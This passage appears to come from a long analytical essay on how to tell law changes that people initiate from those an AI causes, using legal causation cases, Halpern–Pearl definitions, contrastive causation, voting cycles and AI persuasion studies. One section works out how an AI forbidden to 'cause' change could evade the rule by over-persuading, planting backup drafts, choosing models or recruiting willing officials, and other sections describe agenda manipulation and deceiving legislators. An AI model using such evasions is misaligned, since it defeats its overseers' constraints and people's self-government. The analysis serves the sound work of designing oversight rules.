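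This reasoning treats an AI adviser's hidden aim differently from a voter's false belief about the law. Suppose the AI secretly wants inheritance abolished for its own purposes, but gives the five followers an accurate revenue forecast. Their votes are informed, because what the law will do doesn't depend on why the AI recommended it. Now suppose the AI exaggerates the revenue, or promises to run a replacement tax that it doesn't intend to run. The followers, like the swimmer, are then wrong about what will follow from their choice, so the choice is not informed. Many people who worry about AI worry most about hidden aims, and they may find it strange that a hidden aim alone doesn't make a choice uninformed. The aim could still affect which true facts the AI chose to mention, which raises the separate problem of manipulation.

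### The assembly again

Suppose that in the persuaded majority, all nine supporters have read the bill and heard both sides, and nobody has lied to or threatened them. Under the *Kennedy* version of the doctrine, the law is then the members' change, even though the AI is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. The same holds for the settled majority and the two drafts if the members voted under the same conditions. But if the AI seizes the land registry and abolishes inheritance itself, no human choice comes between its act and the result, so the change is the AI's.

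A vote is harder to classify than a syringe because it combines many choices, and some of them may be free while others are not. The courts' cases involve one intervening person, or a few, so the following extension is not theirs. Let Fi = 1 if member i votes freely, deliberately and with the relevant information, and Fi = 0 otherwise. We could call the law the members' own if

F1V1 + F2V2 + … + F11V11 ≥ 6

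which counts only the yes votes that meet the standard. In the persuaded majority there are nine yes votes. If the AI deceives three of these members, six good votes remain and the law is still the members' own. If it deceives four, only five good votes remain. In the settled majority the AI would have to deceive six. A rule would presumably forbid the lies in any case, but the count shows when they deprive the assembly of its decision.

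The values of Fi have to come from outside the model. A member who would have voted yes without the lie is uninformed in one sense, but the lie made no difference to her vote. We could apply the but-for test to the lie alone, as in the speeding train case.

"Informed" is also difficult to define for people who rely on advice. The man in *Kennedy* knew that the syringe contained heroin. A follower who votes yes only because the AI said so may know only the bill's number. But members have always voted on bills they had not read, trusting a committee or a party leader, and a strict standard would disqualify the votes behind much existing law. A looser standard might require only that the member understood the bill's main effects and could have found out more. Either way, understanding comes in degrees, but Fi can only be 0 or 1.

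### Choices have causes too

Critics, among them the legal philosopher Michael Moore, object that a choice is an event with causes like any other. The equation V5 = A treats member 5's vote as such an event. If a free choice had to be one without causes, the AI could not have persuaded her to make it, and there would be little reason to think that anyone ever chooses freely. If her choice does have causes, there is no reason to think the AI's influence ends with her. Causal influence may well fade with distance and time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes legal doctrines that treat it as a matter of degree, but a vote five minutes after a speech is not remote from it.

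The critics also charge that judges use the language of causation for what is really a policy about whom to hold responsible. The list of conditions gives them some support. An intentional later act can break the chain, while a careless one doesn't, although the two may contribute equally to the harm. Common-law judges also have a maxim that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. Somebody's intention clearly bears on how much we should blame him, but it is much harder to see how it could affect what his act caused. Judges admit part of this. Lord Bingham wrote in *Kennedy* that causation is "not a single, unvarying concept", and the Supreme Court said in 2013 that its meaning is "heavily context-specific". The law lecturer Cherkassky finds the courts' use of causation particularly inconsistent in *Kennedy* and two other cases about unlawful acts followed by a death.

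Courts don't always let a free choice break the chain of causation. In *R v Blaue*, a man stabbed a woman who then refused treatment because of her religion, knowing that she would die without it. The court held that the attacker had caused her death, although her refusal appears to have been free, deliberate and informed. In *R v Wallace*, which reached the Court of Appeal in 2018, an acid attack had left a man paralysed and in constant pain, and he chose euthanasia in Belgium. The trial judge ruled that his request and the doctors' actions were free and voluntary acts that broke the chain. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and academic critics accused it of departing from *Kennedy*.

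In both of these cases, the victim chose freely between terrible options, but the attacker had made the options terrible. The man with the syringe was under no such pressure from his supplier, and that difference could justify treating the two cases differently from his. If we adopt this distinction for societies, we have to ask both whether people chose freely and who left them with those choices.

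Defenders of the principle can reply that Hart and Honoré did not need choices to be uncaused, because their claim was about how people select one cause from many. There is evidence that they described this habit correctly. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* cites two psychological studies which confirmed that when a human action and a natural event both contribute to an outcome, people tend to favour the free and deliberate action as the cause. This supports the principle as a description of how people assign causes, but the habit could still be a bad rule for assigning them.

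One philosophical reply is compatibilism, the position that a choice can have causes and still be free, as long as it comes about through the person's own reasoning. On this account, a member who changes her mind because of a sound argument has used her judgement, while a threat or a lie bypasses it. The defender then no longer has to show that the AI's influence stopped at the vote, but must say which kinds of influence leave a person's judgement intact. Sound arguments, threats and lies are clear cases. Flattery is somewhere in between, as is an argument that the AI picked because it works on people with member 5's personality.

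A third reply is that the rule is a policy, but a good one. The academic writers whose work the Court of Appeal summarises in *Field* value the autonomy principle because it limits criminal responsibility to the defendant's own acts. A similar policy might suit a rule for AI even better, because the purpose of that rule is to let people decide things for themselves. An AI that answers legislators' questions honestly should not have to stop answering because somebody might act on the answers. But on this defence, the distinction between changes people initiated and changes an AI caused rests on respect for people's choices, not on what caused what.

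### When the persuader escapes

Even if persuasion doesn't count as causation, persuaders don't usually escape criminal liability, because somebody who encourages a crime can be guilty as an accomplice without having caused it. Williams argued that judges developed this secondary liability because they regarded an informed choice as breaking the chain of causation. But a person can be an accomplice only if someone else commits a crime. In *Kennedy*, the user committed no crime by injecting himself, so the supplier could not be liable as an accomplice to his death.

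An AI that persuades an assembly to abolish inheritance is in the supplier's position. It is not the cause, because the members vote freely, and it is not an accomplice, because passing a law is not a crime. If one AI honestly advised 200 parliaments and all of them adopted its recommendations, each law would count as human-initiated. The doctrine therefore doesn't address the fear that the world's laws are coming to reflect a single adviser's views. The law had less need to deal with this when advice came from many people who disagreed with one another.

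Lawyers have started to consider AI persuasion, though mostly in connection with harm. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) discusses when civilians lose their protection from attack in war, which happens while they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance requires, among other things, that the civilian's act bring about the harm in one causal step or form an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. A but-for connection is not enough. Financing or making weapons may be indispensable to an attack and still not count as direct participation, while a lookout at an ambush takes a direct part even if the attackers could have managed without one.

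Saito and colleagues say that when an AI gets a civilian to cause harm "by persuading, recommending, or misleading", the civilian remains the proximate cause. This matches the principle behind *Kennedy*, but it carries limited weight because they make the point in passing, without argument, about a type of case they set aside. They also apply it to people whom the AI misled, while *Kennedy* makes an exception for deception. This difference may arise because the law of war has a different purpose. It has to settle whether soldiers may attack the civilian, who can be dangerous whether or not he knows the truth.

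The paper mainly addresses the opposite case, in which a person sets an AI in motion. A hacktivist tells a group of AI agents to attack a military supplier's network and then leaves, and over the next hours or days the agents choose the methods and carry out the attack. Unlike someone who lays a mine, the hacktivist has not decided in advance what the agents will do, and no human makes the later decisions. The paper concludes that the guidance would class the hacktivist with scientists and arms manufacturers as an indirect participant, which conflicts with the guidance's purpose. It proposes recording how much of an operation the human specified, on a five-level scale from a complete plan to an objective alone.

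The same scale could help with laws. If an assembly passes a detailed inheritance act and has an AI administer it, the assembly has chosen almost everything that follows. Suppose instead that an AI has wide powers, the assembly tells it to reduce inequality, and it abolishes inheritance. The members freely chose the aim of reducing inequality and perhaps not much else, since they did not make an informed choice to abolish inheritance.

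Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists proximate cause among its factors for weighing a potential harm, which suggests that helping a human who does the harm generally counts for less than doing it directly. But it is one factor among several, so a human's free choice does not cancel Claude's contribution in the way that the user's choice cancelled the supplier's in *Kennedy*. Under the constitution's absolute prohibitions, an attacker's free, deliberate and informed decision to carry out a bioweapons attack would not excuse Claude for assisting it.

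### How people judge an AI and its user

If ordinary people shared Hart and Honoré's principle, they would at least find a rule based on it easy to accept. Carro and Lagnado's experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* partly test whether they do. Participants from the UK and the US read a version of the bank-hacking story and rated how far the user and the AI each caused the losses, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

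In the first study, 50 participants read one story, in which the user asked for money and the AI chose to get it by hacking. The second study compared three versions of the story, and a little over 50 people read each. The third, with about 80 people per version, swapped the roles of the human and the AI. The table gives the average ratings for causality.

| Story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack (first study) | 42 | 80 |
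| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack (second study) | 51 | 80 |
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 83 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 92 | 25–27 |

Some of these results fit the principle. When an AI set a harmless goal and a human chose to commit a crime, participants treated the AI as little more than a background condition. When a human ordered the hacking and an AI carried it out, participants rated the human higher, although the AI acted last. This also fits, because the principle requires a responsible agent and participants may have regarded the AI as a tool.

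The view fits the ratings much less well when the AI orders the hacking and the human does it. On this view, if the human obeyed freely and knowingly, his act should be the cause and the AI's order only a condition. Participants did rate the human higher, but they still gave the AI 57, so they seem to have treated the human's choice as reducing the AI's part without removing it. They also rated a human who gave the order higher than an AI that did, at 82 against 57.

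Participants' causality ratings also reflected more than the but-for test. Participants estimated how likely the losses would have been without each contribution. In both versions where one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, these estimates did not differ significantly between the human and the AI, yet participants rated the human at least 20 points higher on causality.

Two further studies show how much the ratings depend on who else appears in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added the company that had developed the AI and neglected safety, participants gave the company a high causality rating. The user's rating fell, while the AI's stayed about the same. In the other study, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that executed it. Where the user had asked only for money, his causality rating fell from 51 to 25,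 although he had done the same thing.

These results are some evidence of how jurors or voters might react when something goes wrong, but much weaker evidence about whose change a new law is. The participants judged a crime with obvious victims, and intentions and broken norms strongly affected their ratings. An assembly that lawfully abolishes inheritance breaks no norm, and people disagree about whether abolition does harm. The stories also had one user, while a law has many supporters who came to it for different reasons. The AI in the role-swapped stories gave instructions, whereas an adviser would give reasons. Citizens might not agree about who caused the law, since those who welcome the end of inheritance could credit the assembly while those who oppose it blame the AI. Even if they did agree, that would not show whether the assembly's members had understood the law or whether it would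 have passed without the AI.

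## The view that causation cannot do the sorting

Citizens may agree about every event that led to the inheritance law and still disagree about whether the change was theirs or the AI's. Sceptics conclude that the disagreement isn't really about causes, so a rule for telling human-initiated changes from AI-caused ones has to use something other than causation. Their four arguments concern the choice of model, the number of competing definitions, the meaning of "ours", and the behaviour of an AI that has to obey a causal test.

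### Verdicts that depend on the model

Suppose a government stops recording inheritances and orders its AI to stop too, when either one stopping would have ended the practice. If one variable stands for both the government's order and its own stopping, the AI is not a cause on the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. If the order instead has its own variable O, and G and H record whether the government and the AI stop, then G = O and H = O. The practice survives if we set both G and H to 0, but not if we set only one to 0. G and H are therefore a joint cause, and the AI is part of it. Both models describe what happened correctly and differ only in whether they list the order and the government's stopping separately.

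*Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) compares two logically equivalent models of a doorbell, one of which has an extra variable that merely combines two others. When the extra variable is included, one of those two variables is no longer a cause of the outcome under the original Halpern–Pearl definition.

Adding detail to a causal model does not necessarily settle whether one thing caused another. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), Halpern starts with a model of two variables, A and B, and keeps adding more variables. Each new model agrees with the previous one about all the variables they share, yet the answer to whether A caused B alternates between no and yes indefinitely. Suitable assumptions about what is normal stop the alternation, but someone must defend those assumptions.

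The problem is manageable for machines. Rosenberg and Glymour, reviewing Halpern's book, say that when a machine of known design goes wrong, there is a fact of the matter about which components failed and which replacements would fix it. They expect less agreement in law and everyday life, where judgements vary with how people describe the events and get mixed up with moral feelings.

A civilization has no known design. The usual causal models assume that the variables inside the model don't affect the background conditions outside it. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, object that a model of supply and demand can't be expected to include every variable that both affects and is affected by supply and demand. An inheritance law raises the same difficulty, since it depends on house prices, family size and party loyalties, and may change all of them. Park and colleagues'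 framework doesn't need the assumption, but its user still has to specify how much the actual and imagined worlds have in common.

Even a causal model that all sides accepted might be unusable. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) reports that the exact methods for finding Halpern–Pearl causes handle only yes-or-no variables and require all the model's equations. The paper's approximate algorithms can work without the equations, but they need some way to check whether a given intervention would have prevented the outcome. This could be a simulator or a physical system to experiment on, but nobody has a simulator of a whole society that all sides would trust.

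The best reply is to choose the model in advance. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), the analyst specifies a pool of suspects (the events that may count as causes) and a pool of witnesses (the facts that may be held fixed). An overseer could publish both lists before the AI acts, so that nobody can pick the variables to suit a verdict. The overseer could also use several models and reach a verdict only where they agree.

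The AI's seizure of the land registry would pass this stricter test under the modified definition. The seizure is a cause if the model records that the members' planned vote never took place, and part of a joint cause if the model records only that they were ready to vote. The reply seems adequate for an event like that or for a single recorded vote. It is much weaker for a slow change in customs, because experts would disagree about what belongs on the lists.

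### Too many definitions

People who agree on a model can still disagree on the definition, and Halpern accepts that he can't prove his is right. Researchers mostly look for an example in which the current definition gives a strange result, then write a new definition that avoids it. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Beckers says it is unrealistic to expect this method to succeed by itself, because "there are too many examples and even more intuitions". He cites *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay* (2010) by Clark Glymour and colleagues for this point.

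A rough count supports it. Philosophers have intuitions about a few dozen cases at most, but an outcome that depends on n yes-or-no variables can follow any of 2 to the power 2ⁿ equations. That makes 16 equations for two variables and more than four billion for five. For an assembly of 11 members, the number of possible voting rules has 617 digits.

Researchers are still revising definitions of actual causation. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) proves that a definition that Andreas and Günther published in 2025 is equivalent to one of their earlier ones, although two of its conditions are different. Reyd and colleagues describe the definition of general causation as "mainly accepted" and that of actual causation as "still under debate".

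Some researchers now judge definitions of actual causation by what they are for. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), Beckers derives a definition from how actual causes are used to learn a causal model. On this definition, X caused Y if Y depends on X in some simplified version of the true model. This gives the definition a justification besides intuition, but Beckers accepts that its results on the many examples in the literature must also be defensible. A rule about human freedom has a different purpose from learning a model, so it may need a different definition.

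Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, starts from the aim of finding out where to intervene, which is closer to an overseer's purpose. He argues that there are at least three legitimate concepts of actual cause, and each provides different information about how to prevent the outcome. The table applies them to the assembly.

| Fischer's concept | Similar to | Example | How to stop the law |
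|---|---|---|---|
| Total cause | But-for test | AI's advice, persuaded majority | Silence the AI |
| Path-changing cause | Modified Halpern–Pearl | AI's draft, two drafts | Withdraw the AI's draft and keep the commission from tabling its own |
| Contributing cause | Older Halpern–Pearl versions | AI's advice, settled majority | Silence the AI and change two settled votes |

The distinction helps most when two parties are both causes but only one has control. In an example Fischer takes from Halpern, a bulb lights only if two switches are set to the same side. Person A sets the first switch to the left or the right. Person B sees this and, wanting the bulb on, sets the second switch to match. Fischer classes B's action as a total cause of the light and A's as merely path-changing.

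In a political version, a commission might choose between two drafts of the inheritance law. The AI then backs whichever draft the commission chose, and the law passes only if the commission and the AI agree. An overseer who hears only that both were causes would not learn that the commission decided the text while the AI decided whether there would be a law.

Suárez is also a pluralist, and holds in *Quiet Causation* that no fundamental theory can capture the whole concept of causation. If the pluralists are right, the long search for a single definition is no reason to give up on causation, because there may be several good ones. But then the question "Did the AI cause the law?" has several correct answers, and whoever writes the rule has to choose among them by deciding what the rule should protect.

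### Whether "ours" already means "acceptable"

Suppose two citizens accept the same model of the persuaded majority, including how each member would have voted in every circumstance. Both know that the AI won over member 5 by opening with a story about her late father. One considers this ordinary rhetoric and calls the law the assembly's own, while the other considers it manipulation and calls the law the AI's. No further causal fact would settle their dispute. Perhaps calling a change "ours" just means that it came about in an acceptable way. If so, a rule that permits human-initiated changes permits whatever its author finds acceptable, and the causal language only hides the author's choice.

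Value judgements also affect what people count as a cause. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock cite psychological research in which ideas about what is normal or typical often influenced judgements of actual causation. Fischer uses such ideas to limit the number of causes. When a child drowns while a lifeguard stays ashore, the Queen of England has also failed to save the child. To avoid counting her as a cause, Fischer suggests that a model should include only serious possibilities. A rescue by the lifeguard is a serious possibility, partly because saving the child is the lifeguard's duty.

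Fischer admits that this makes causation depend on norms, but he accepts that consequence because people's causal judgements already depend on them. A sceptic will object that if a model of the inheritance debate includes only what an AI could reasonably be expected to do, somebody's view of an AI's duties has partly determined the verdict before the calculation starts.

Accounts of causation that appeal to normality have especial difficulty with lasting influence. In Halpern's first version, an event counts as a cause only if the alternative that shows its effect is at least as normal as what actually happened. A gardener who reliably waters her plants therefore does not count as a cause of their survival, because neglecting them would be less normal. By the same reasoning, an AI that has drafted every law for thirty years would no longer count as a cause of any of them. Halpern's later,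 graded version compares the candidate causes with each other, and the gardener becomes the cause again because it is more normal for her to skip the watering than for the sun not to shine.

Rosenberg and Glymour object that Halpern adjusts what counts as normal to get the verdict he wants. Halpern first considers treating it as abnormal for Billy, whose aim is perfect, to throw and miss. Suzy's throw would then be a cause only in combination with Billy's. A few lines later, Halpern decides that Billy's missing isn't so abnormal. Rosenberg and Glymour compare this to arguing, "I need it to be the case that p; therefore, p".

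But they also test causal verdicts against moral ones. For example, they reject the modified definition's verdict on the obedient gang because they find it morally intolerable. If researchers revise a definition of cause until it matches their views about who is responsible, they can't then use it as independent support for those views.

Defenders of causation can reply that a causal finding can inform a value judgement without replacing it. Causation has this role in Beckers's *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, where an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it had control over its act, the act caused the outcome, and the agent believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting otherwise. Blame and praise are a further step, which requires judging whether the outcome was good or bad and what the agent would have had to give up to act differently.

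An overseer could likewise separate the two steps. They would first ask how the law depended on the AI's act, using a test with as few norms in it as possible, such as the but-for test with a stated alternative. They would then ask whether people accept that kind of influence. The causal step matters because it can clear the AI. If member 5 left the room before the AI told its story, the story had no effect on her vote, and the fact that it was manipulative is no reason to attribute the law to the AI. We couldn't learn this by asking only whether the story was acceptable.

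The reply shows that causation is useful, but it also supports much of the sceptics' view. In the dispute about member 5, the causal step gives the same result for both citizens, and the second step decides whose law it is. Responsibility also doesn't always require causation. Beckers mentions that a captain is responsible for everything that happens on the ship. A society could similarly hold an AI's operator answerable for all changes in some area, such as the land registry, without first asking who caused them.

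### What an AI would do to avoid being the cause

A rule also affects what the AI does before anyone judges its actions. An AI might be given the task of getting inheritance abolished, with the sole restriction that it must not be a cause of societal change. Its approach would depend on which test defines "cause". The invented cases below apply the tests.

Under the but-for test, the AI would look for outcomes that don't depend on it, and it could create some of them itself. Suppose the law needs six votes, four members already support it, and the AI talks to the others one at a time. If it persuades two, the law has six votes, and each of the two conversations is a but-for cause. If it persuades a third, the law has seven votes and would still pass if any one of the conversations hadn't happened, so none of them is a but-for cause. The AI therefore has a reason to persuade more people than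 it needs.

An AI could also create a backup draft by persuading the commission to prepare one and then tabling its own. The law would still pass if we removed either act alone. An overseer can close this loophole by imagining all the AI's acts removed at once, but that doesn't help if another company's AI is ready to act as a backup. An AI penalised for every difference from a world without it may also have a reason to undo its own results.

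Extra votes and backup drafts are less useful under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, since each of the three conversations is still part of a joint cause. But if the AI keeps its own causal accounts, it can choose the variables. For the government's order, it would prefer the model in which a single variable covers both the order and the government's own stopping, because the AI is not part of a cause in that model. This is a good reason to let somebody else choose the model.

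If a free human choice is enough to make a change count as ours, the AI would look for willing people. Instead of seizing the land registry, it could find an official who has the legal power to suspend the registry and already wants to abolish inheritance, and give him accurate instructions. His act would be free, deliberate and informed, so the change would count as his. If each official independently has a 1% chance of being willing, an AI that approaches 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one. An AI in contact with millions of people could find somebody to carry out almost any change without persuading anyone.

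In all these cases, the AI avoids being the cause without making the change any less likely. Beckers's bombing example is an extreme case, since the second assassin makes himself less likely to be the cause of the explosion by guaranteeing that it happens. Beckers notes that making an outcome less likely usually also makes an agent less likely to cause it, because nobody can cause an outcome that doesn't occur. Where the two aims conflict, he argues in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* that an agent should first minimise the probability of the outcome, and only then the probability of causing it.

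Beckers keeps the second aim because of cases like a firing squad of ten trained marksmen, each certain that the prisoner will die even if he himself doesn't shoot. No single shot changes the probability of the death, so if only that probability mattered, nobody would be responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable and holds each marksman responsible, because each could have avoided being a cause of the death without making it more likely.

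This ordering suits explosions and murders, which are bad whoever causes them, but it doesn't transfer directly to societal change. Suppose the AI expects the inheritance law to have an 80% chance of passing if it argues in favour, 50% if it stays silent and 20% if it argues against. If the outcome to avoid is that the law passes, the AI should argue against it, which again means trying to keep society as it is. If the outcome to avoid is that the law fails, the AI should argue in favour. It can't minimise both probabilities, because they always add up to 100%.

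The outcome to avoid therefore has to be something other than the change itself. It could instead be that inheritance ends without six free and informed votes in the assembly. The ordering then rules out recruiting the official, because his act would end inheritance without a vote. The AI could still give accurate advice to more members than the law needs. But the rule's author now has to say what makes a vote free and informed. Much of the rule then describes an acceptable procedure, as the sceptics expected, and the question of who caused the law becomes secondary.

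Causation still matters, though. An AI that tried to minimise the probability of unchosen changes from every source would have a reason to police politics, for instance by silencing a party leader whose lies might win a vote. To prevent this, the rule could cover only the AI's own acts, forbidding any that would make an unchosen change more likely than if the AI stayed silent. This comparison is causal, but it concerns how an act would change the probabilities, so the AI can make it without deciding what actually caused any particular law.

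## Options and advice supplied by an AI

An AI can shape a law without making any of the decisions, by preparing the options people vote on or by advising them before they vote. Suppose an assembly has to decide what to do about inheritance and asks an AI to prepare the debate. The table lists six things the AI might do. In each invented example, the assembly would have decided differently if the AI had not acted, and nobody else would have done the same thing.

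| What the AI does | Example | Whose change, if a free and informed choice settles it | What a sceptic would ask instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an option | It drafts a cap on inheritance that nobody had thought of, and the assembly adopts it | The members' | Did they want drafts from an AI? |
| Removes an option | It leaves the cap off the list, and the assembly abolishes inheritance | The members' only if they knew that a cap was possible | Did they ask for a shortlist? |
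| Orders the menu | It decides which options the members vote on first | The members', if they understand the procedure | Did they let the AI choose the order? |
| Informs | It gives an accurate revenue forecast | The members' | Did they get the figures for both sides? |
| Recommends | It argues for abolition | The members' under *Kennedy*, but not if their motives must be independent of the AI | Did they want a recommendation or only facts? |
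| Manipulates | It lies about the revenue, or flatters a member until she agrees | Not the members' if it lied, unclear if it flattered | Would they have accepted this if they had known? |

The but-for test, the Halpern–Pearl and sufficient-set definitions, and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility all give the same result for the six acts. Each act changed the outcome, so each is a cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. Halpern's appeal to normality could again distinguish some of them, because an AI whose job is to list every draft departs from the default only when it leaves one out.

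Removing an option is the hardest case for the view that people initiated whatever they freely chose, because an assembly's members may choose freely among the options left. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) adopt a definition of coercion as limiting somebody's acceptable choices to one. They suggest that a search engine could have coercive power over people who rely on it, because it can hide results to suit its own objectives. An assembly that sees only the drafts on the AI's list is in a similar position.

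### A reform rather than nothing, this reform rather than that

When people choose a reform from an AI's menu, one might credit the AI with there being a reform at all and the people with which reform it was. Contrastive theories of causation can express this division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists three versions, which add an alternative to the effect, to the cause, or to both. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer proposed the third in 2005. On his view, a complete causal claim has the form "c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*". *A Defense of Causal Invariantism* (Montminy and Russo, 2015) gives his test roughly as follows: the claim is true if e\* would have happened had c\* happened.

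Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* illustrates the idea with a railway switch that has three settings. One sends the train down a broken track to disaster, and the other two send it to the station, slowly on the local track or quickly on the express track. Somebody sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. Choosing local rather than broken caused them to arrive, while choosing local rather than express caused them only to arrive slowly rather than quickly, since they would have arrived either way.

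Schaffer does not discuss AI, but his test applies easily to a menu. Suppose an AI drafts two bills, one to abolish inheritance and one to cap it. Nobody else has a draft, so inheritance would have continued unchanged if the AI had stayed silent. Nine of the 11 members prefer either reform to none, and seven of the 11 prefer abolition to a cap. The assembly abolishes inheritance. Then:

- The AI's tabling both drafts rather than none caused abolition rather than no reform. (True)
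- The AI's tabling both drafts rather than none caused abolition rather than a cap. (False, because without the drafts there would have been no cap either)
- The members' choosing abolition rather than a cap caused abolition rather than a cap. (True, almost trivially)

The members and the AI each help explain both why there was a reform and why it was abolition. The members could have rejected both drafts, so their votes help explain why there was a reform rather than none. If the AI had tabled only the cap, the assembly would have adopted it, so tabling both drafts rather than the cap alone caused abolition rather than a cap. An AI that can write thousands of drafts could almost always have tabled a different set, whatever the result.

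Anyone who uses contrasts in a rule must therefore fix them in advance. *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (Weber and De Bal, 2015) describes a proposal Schaffer made in 2010 for doing this in court. Schaffer contrasts the defendant's act with lawful conduct, and the result with a better outcome for the plaintiff. Suppose a boy drowns while a lifeguard naps. The court needs to decide whether the lifeguard's napping rather than paying attention caused the death. It doesn't need to consider napping rather than going off for a cigarette, because both are breaches of duty.

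Under a rule for AI, an overseer could compare the actual menu with one that the rule permits. If the AI must list every draft it receives and it leaves out the cap, the overseer asks what the assembly would have done with the full list. This works like the filter that limits the question to the speeding and excludes the train's presence on the track. The comparison requires somebody to write down what a proper menu contains. The law gives judges a standard of lawful conduct, but no comparable standard exists for an AI that compiles political options.

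Contrasts also matter when an auditor traces influence through several steps. In one of Schaffer's examples, a terrorist is about to detonate a bomb with his right forefinger when a dog bites the finger off, so he uses his left. The bite caused him to press with his left finger, and pressing with that finger caused the explosion, yet the bite doesn't seem to have caused it. Schaffer's explanation is that the alternative changes between the two steps. The bite made him use his left finger rather than his right, while the bomb went off because he pressed the button rather than walking away. Similarly, an AI might advise a commission to write its bill in plain English rather than legal jargon. The bill causes the law, but it doesn't follow that the AI's advice caused the law.

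Montminy and Russo agree about the dog but reject Schaffer's theory. They hold that causation is a relation between two events, and that the relevant alternatives depend on the circumstances and on general human norms, not on who is asking. On their account, one auditor can't conclude that the AI wasn't a cause by asking what would have happened if it had stayed silent, while another concludes that it was by asking what would have happened if it had offered different options. But they count moral and social norms among the facts that make an alternative relevant, so the sceptics' objection to norms in causal models applies to them too.

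### Setting the order of the votes

Choosing the order of the options can decide the result, even though it seems the most innocent of the six acts because it adds no option, hides none and changes nobody's mind. Suppose a committee of three must choose whether to abolish inheritance, cap it or make no change.

- Anna prefers abolition to a cap, and a cap to no change.
- Ben prefers a cap to no change, and no change to abolition.
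- Cara prefers no change to abolition, and abolition to a cap, because she thinks that a cap would catch only families without good lawyers.

If the committee votes on two options at a time, abolition beats a cap 2–1, a cap beats no change 2–1, and no change beats abolition 2–1, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. An AI chooses which two options the committee votes on first, and the winner is then put to a vote against the remaining one.

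| First vote | Winner of the first vote | Final result | Final result if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition against a cap | Abolition | No change | A cap |
| A cap against no change | A cap | Abolition | No change |
| Abolition against no change | No change | A cap | Abolition |

An AI that wants abolition first puts the cap against no change. Anna and Ben vote for the cap, and then Anna and Cara vote for abolition over the cap. Ben votes for his favourite both times, but his first vote helps bring about the result he likes least. If he had voted for no change, it would have won the first vote and then beaten abolition. By the but-for test, each winning vote caused the abolition, and so did the AI's choice of order, so Anna, Ben, Cara and the AI each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

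The AI can choose the law even when everyone votes freely, deliberately and with full information. Ben's vote was arguably uninformed, since he didn't see where it would lead, so the last column of the table assumes that all three members know one another's preferences and vote with the final result in mind. If the first vote is between the cap and no change, for example, Ben now sees that a win for the cap would end in abolition, so he votes for no change, which goes on to win. The AI can still get abolition by putting it against no change first. The members see that abolition would go on to beat the cap, while no change would lose to the cap. The first vote is then in effect a choice between abolition and the cap, and abolition wins.

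Letting the committee vote on the order doesn't help, because each order leads to one result, so the members' preferences among orders form the same cycle as their preferences among results. Drawing lots would at least take the choice away from the AI. Compared with a fair draw, the AI's choice of order raises the probability of abolition from one third to 1.

The contrastive theory can only partly describe the AI's role. *Causation and contrast classes* defends a version in which a causal claim is well defined only if all the alternatives to the cause behave alike or none of them leads to the contrasting effect. The AI's order, rather than either of the other two, caused abolition rather than some other result. But the claim that it caused abolition rather than a cap is not well defined, because one of the other orders leads to a cap and the other to no change.

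An AI with this power could also change the outcome by adding an option that nobody adopts. Without the cap, the committee would choose no change over abolition. If the AI adds the cap and has the committee vote on it against no change first, the cap wins that vote and then loses to abolition, so the committee abolishes inheritance (assuming that the members vote for what they prefer at each step). The AI could also determine the outcome by removing one of the three options. Removing no change leads to abolition, removing abolition leads to a cap, and removing the cap leads to no change.

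The AI can change the result by choosing the order of the votes only when the majority's preferences form a circle. If one option would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote, it wins whichever pair comes first. An overseer who knows the members' rankings can check for such a circle and can tell whether an extra or missing option changed the result.

### How persuasive AI is

Someone who controls the agenda works with the preferences people already have, whereas an adviser can change them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI does this, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100. A program then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or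 an AI that discussed something non-political. Persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. After the conversation, participants rated their agreement again. The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with the non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
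| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They trailed AI in the same study by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 points after it.

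The AI's advantage appears to come from the amount of information it delivers. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

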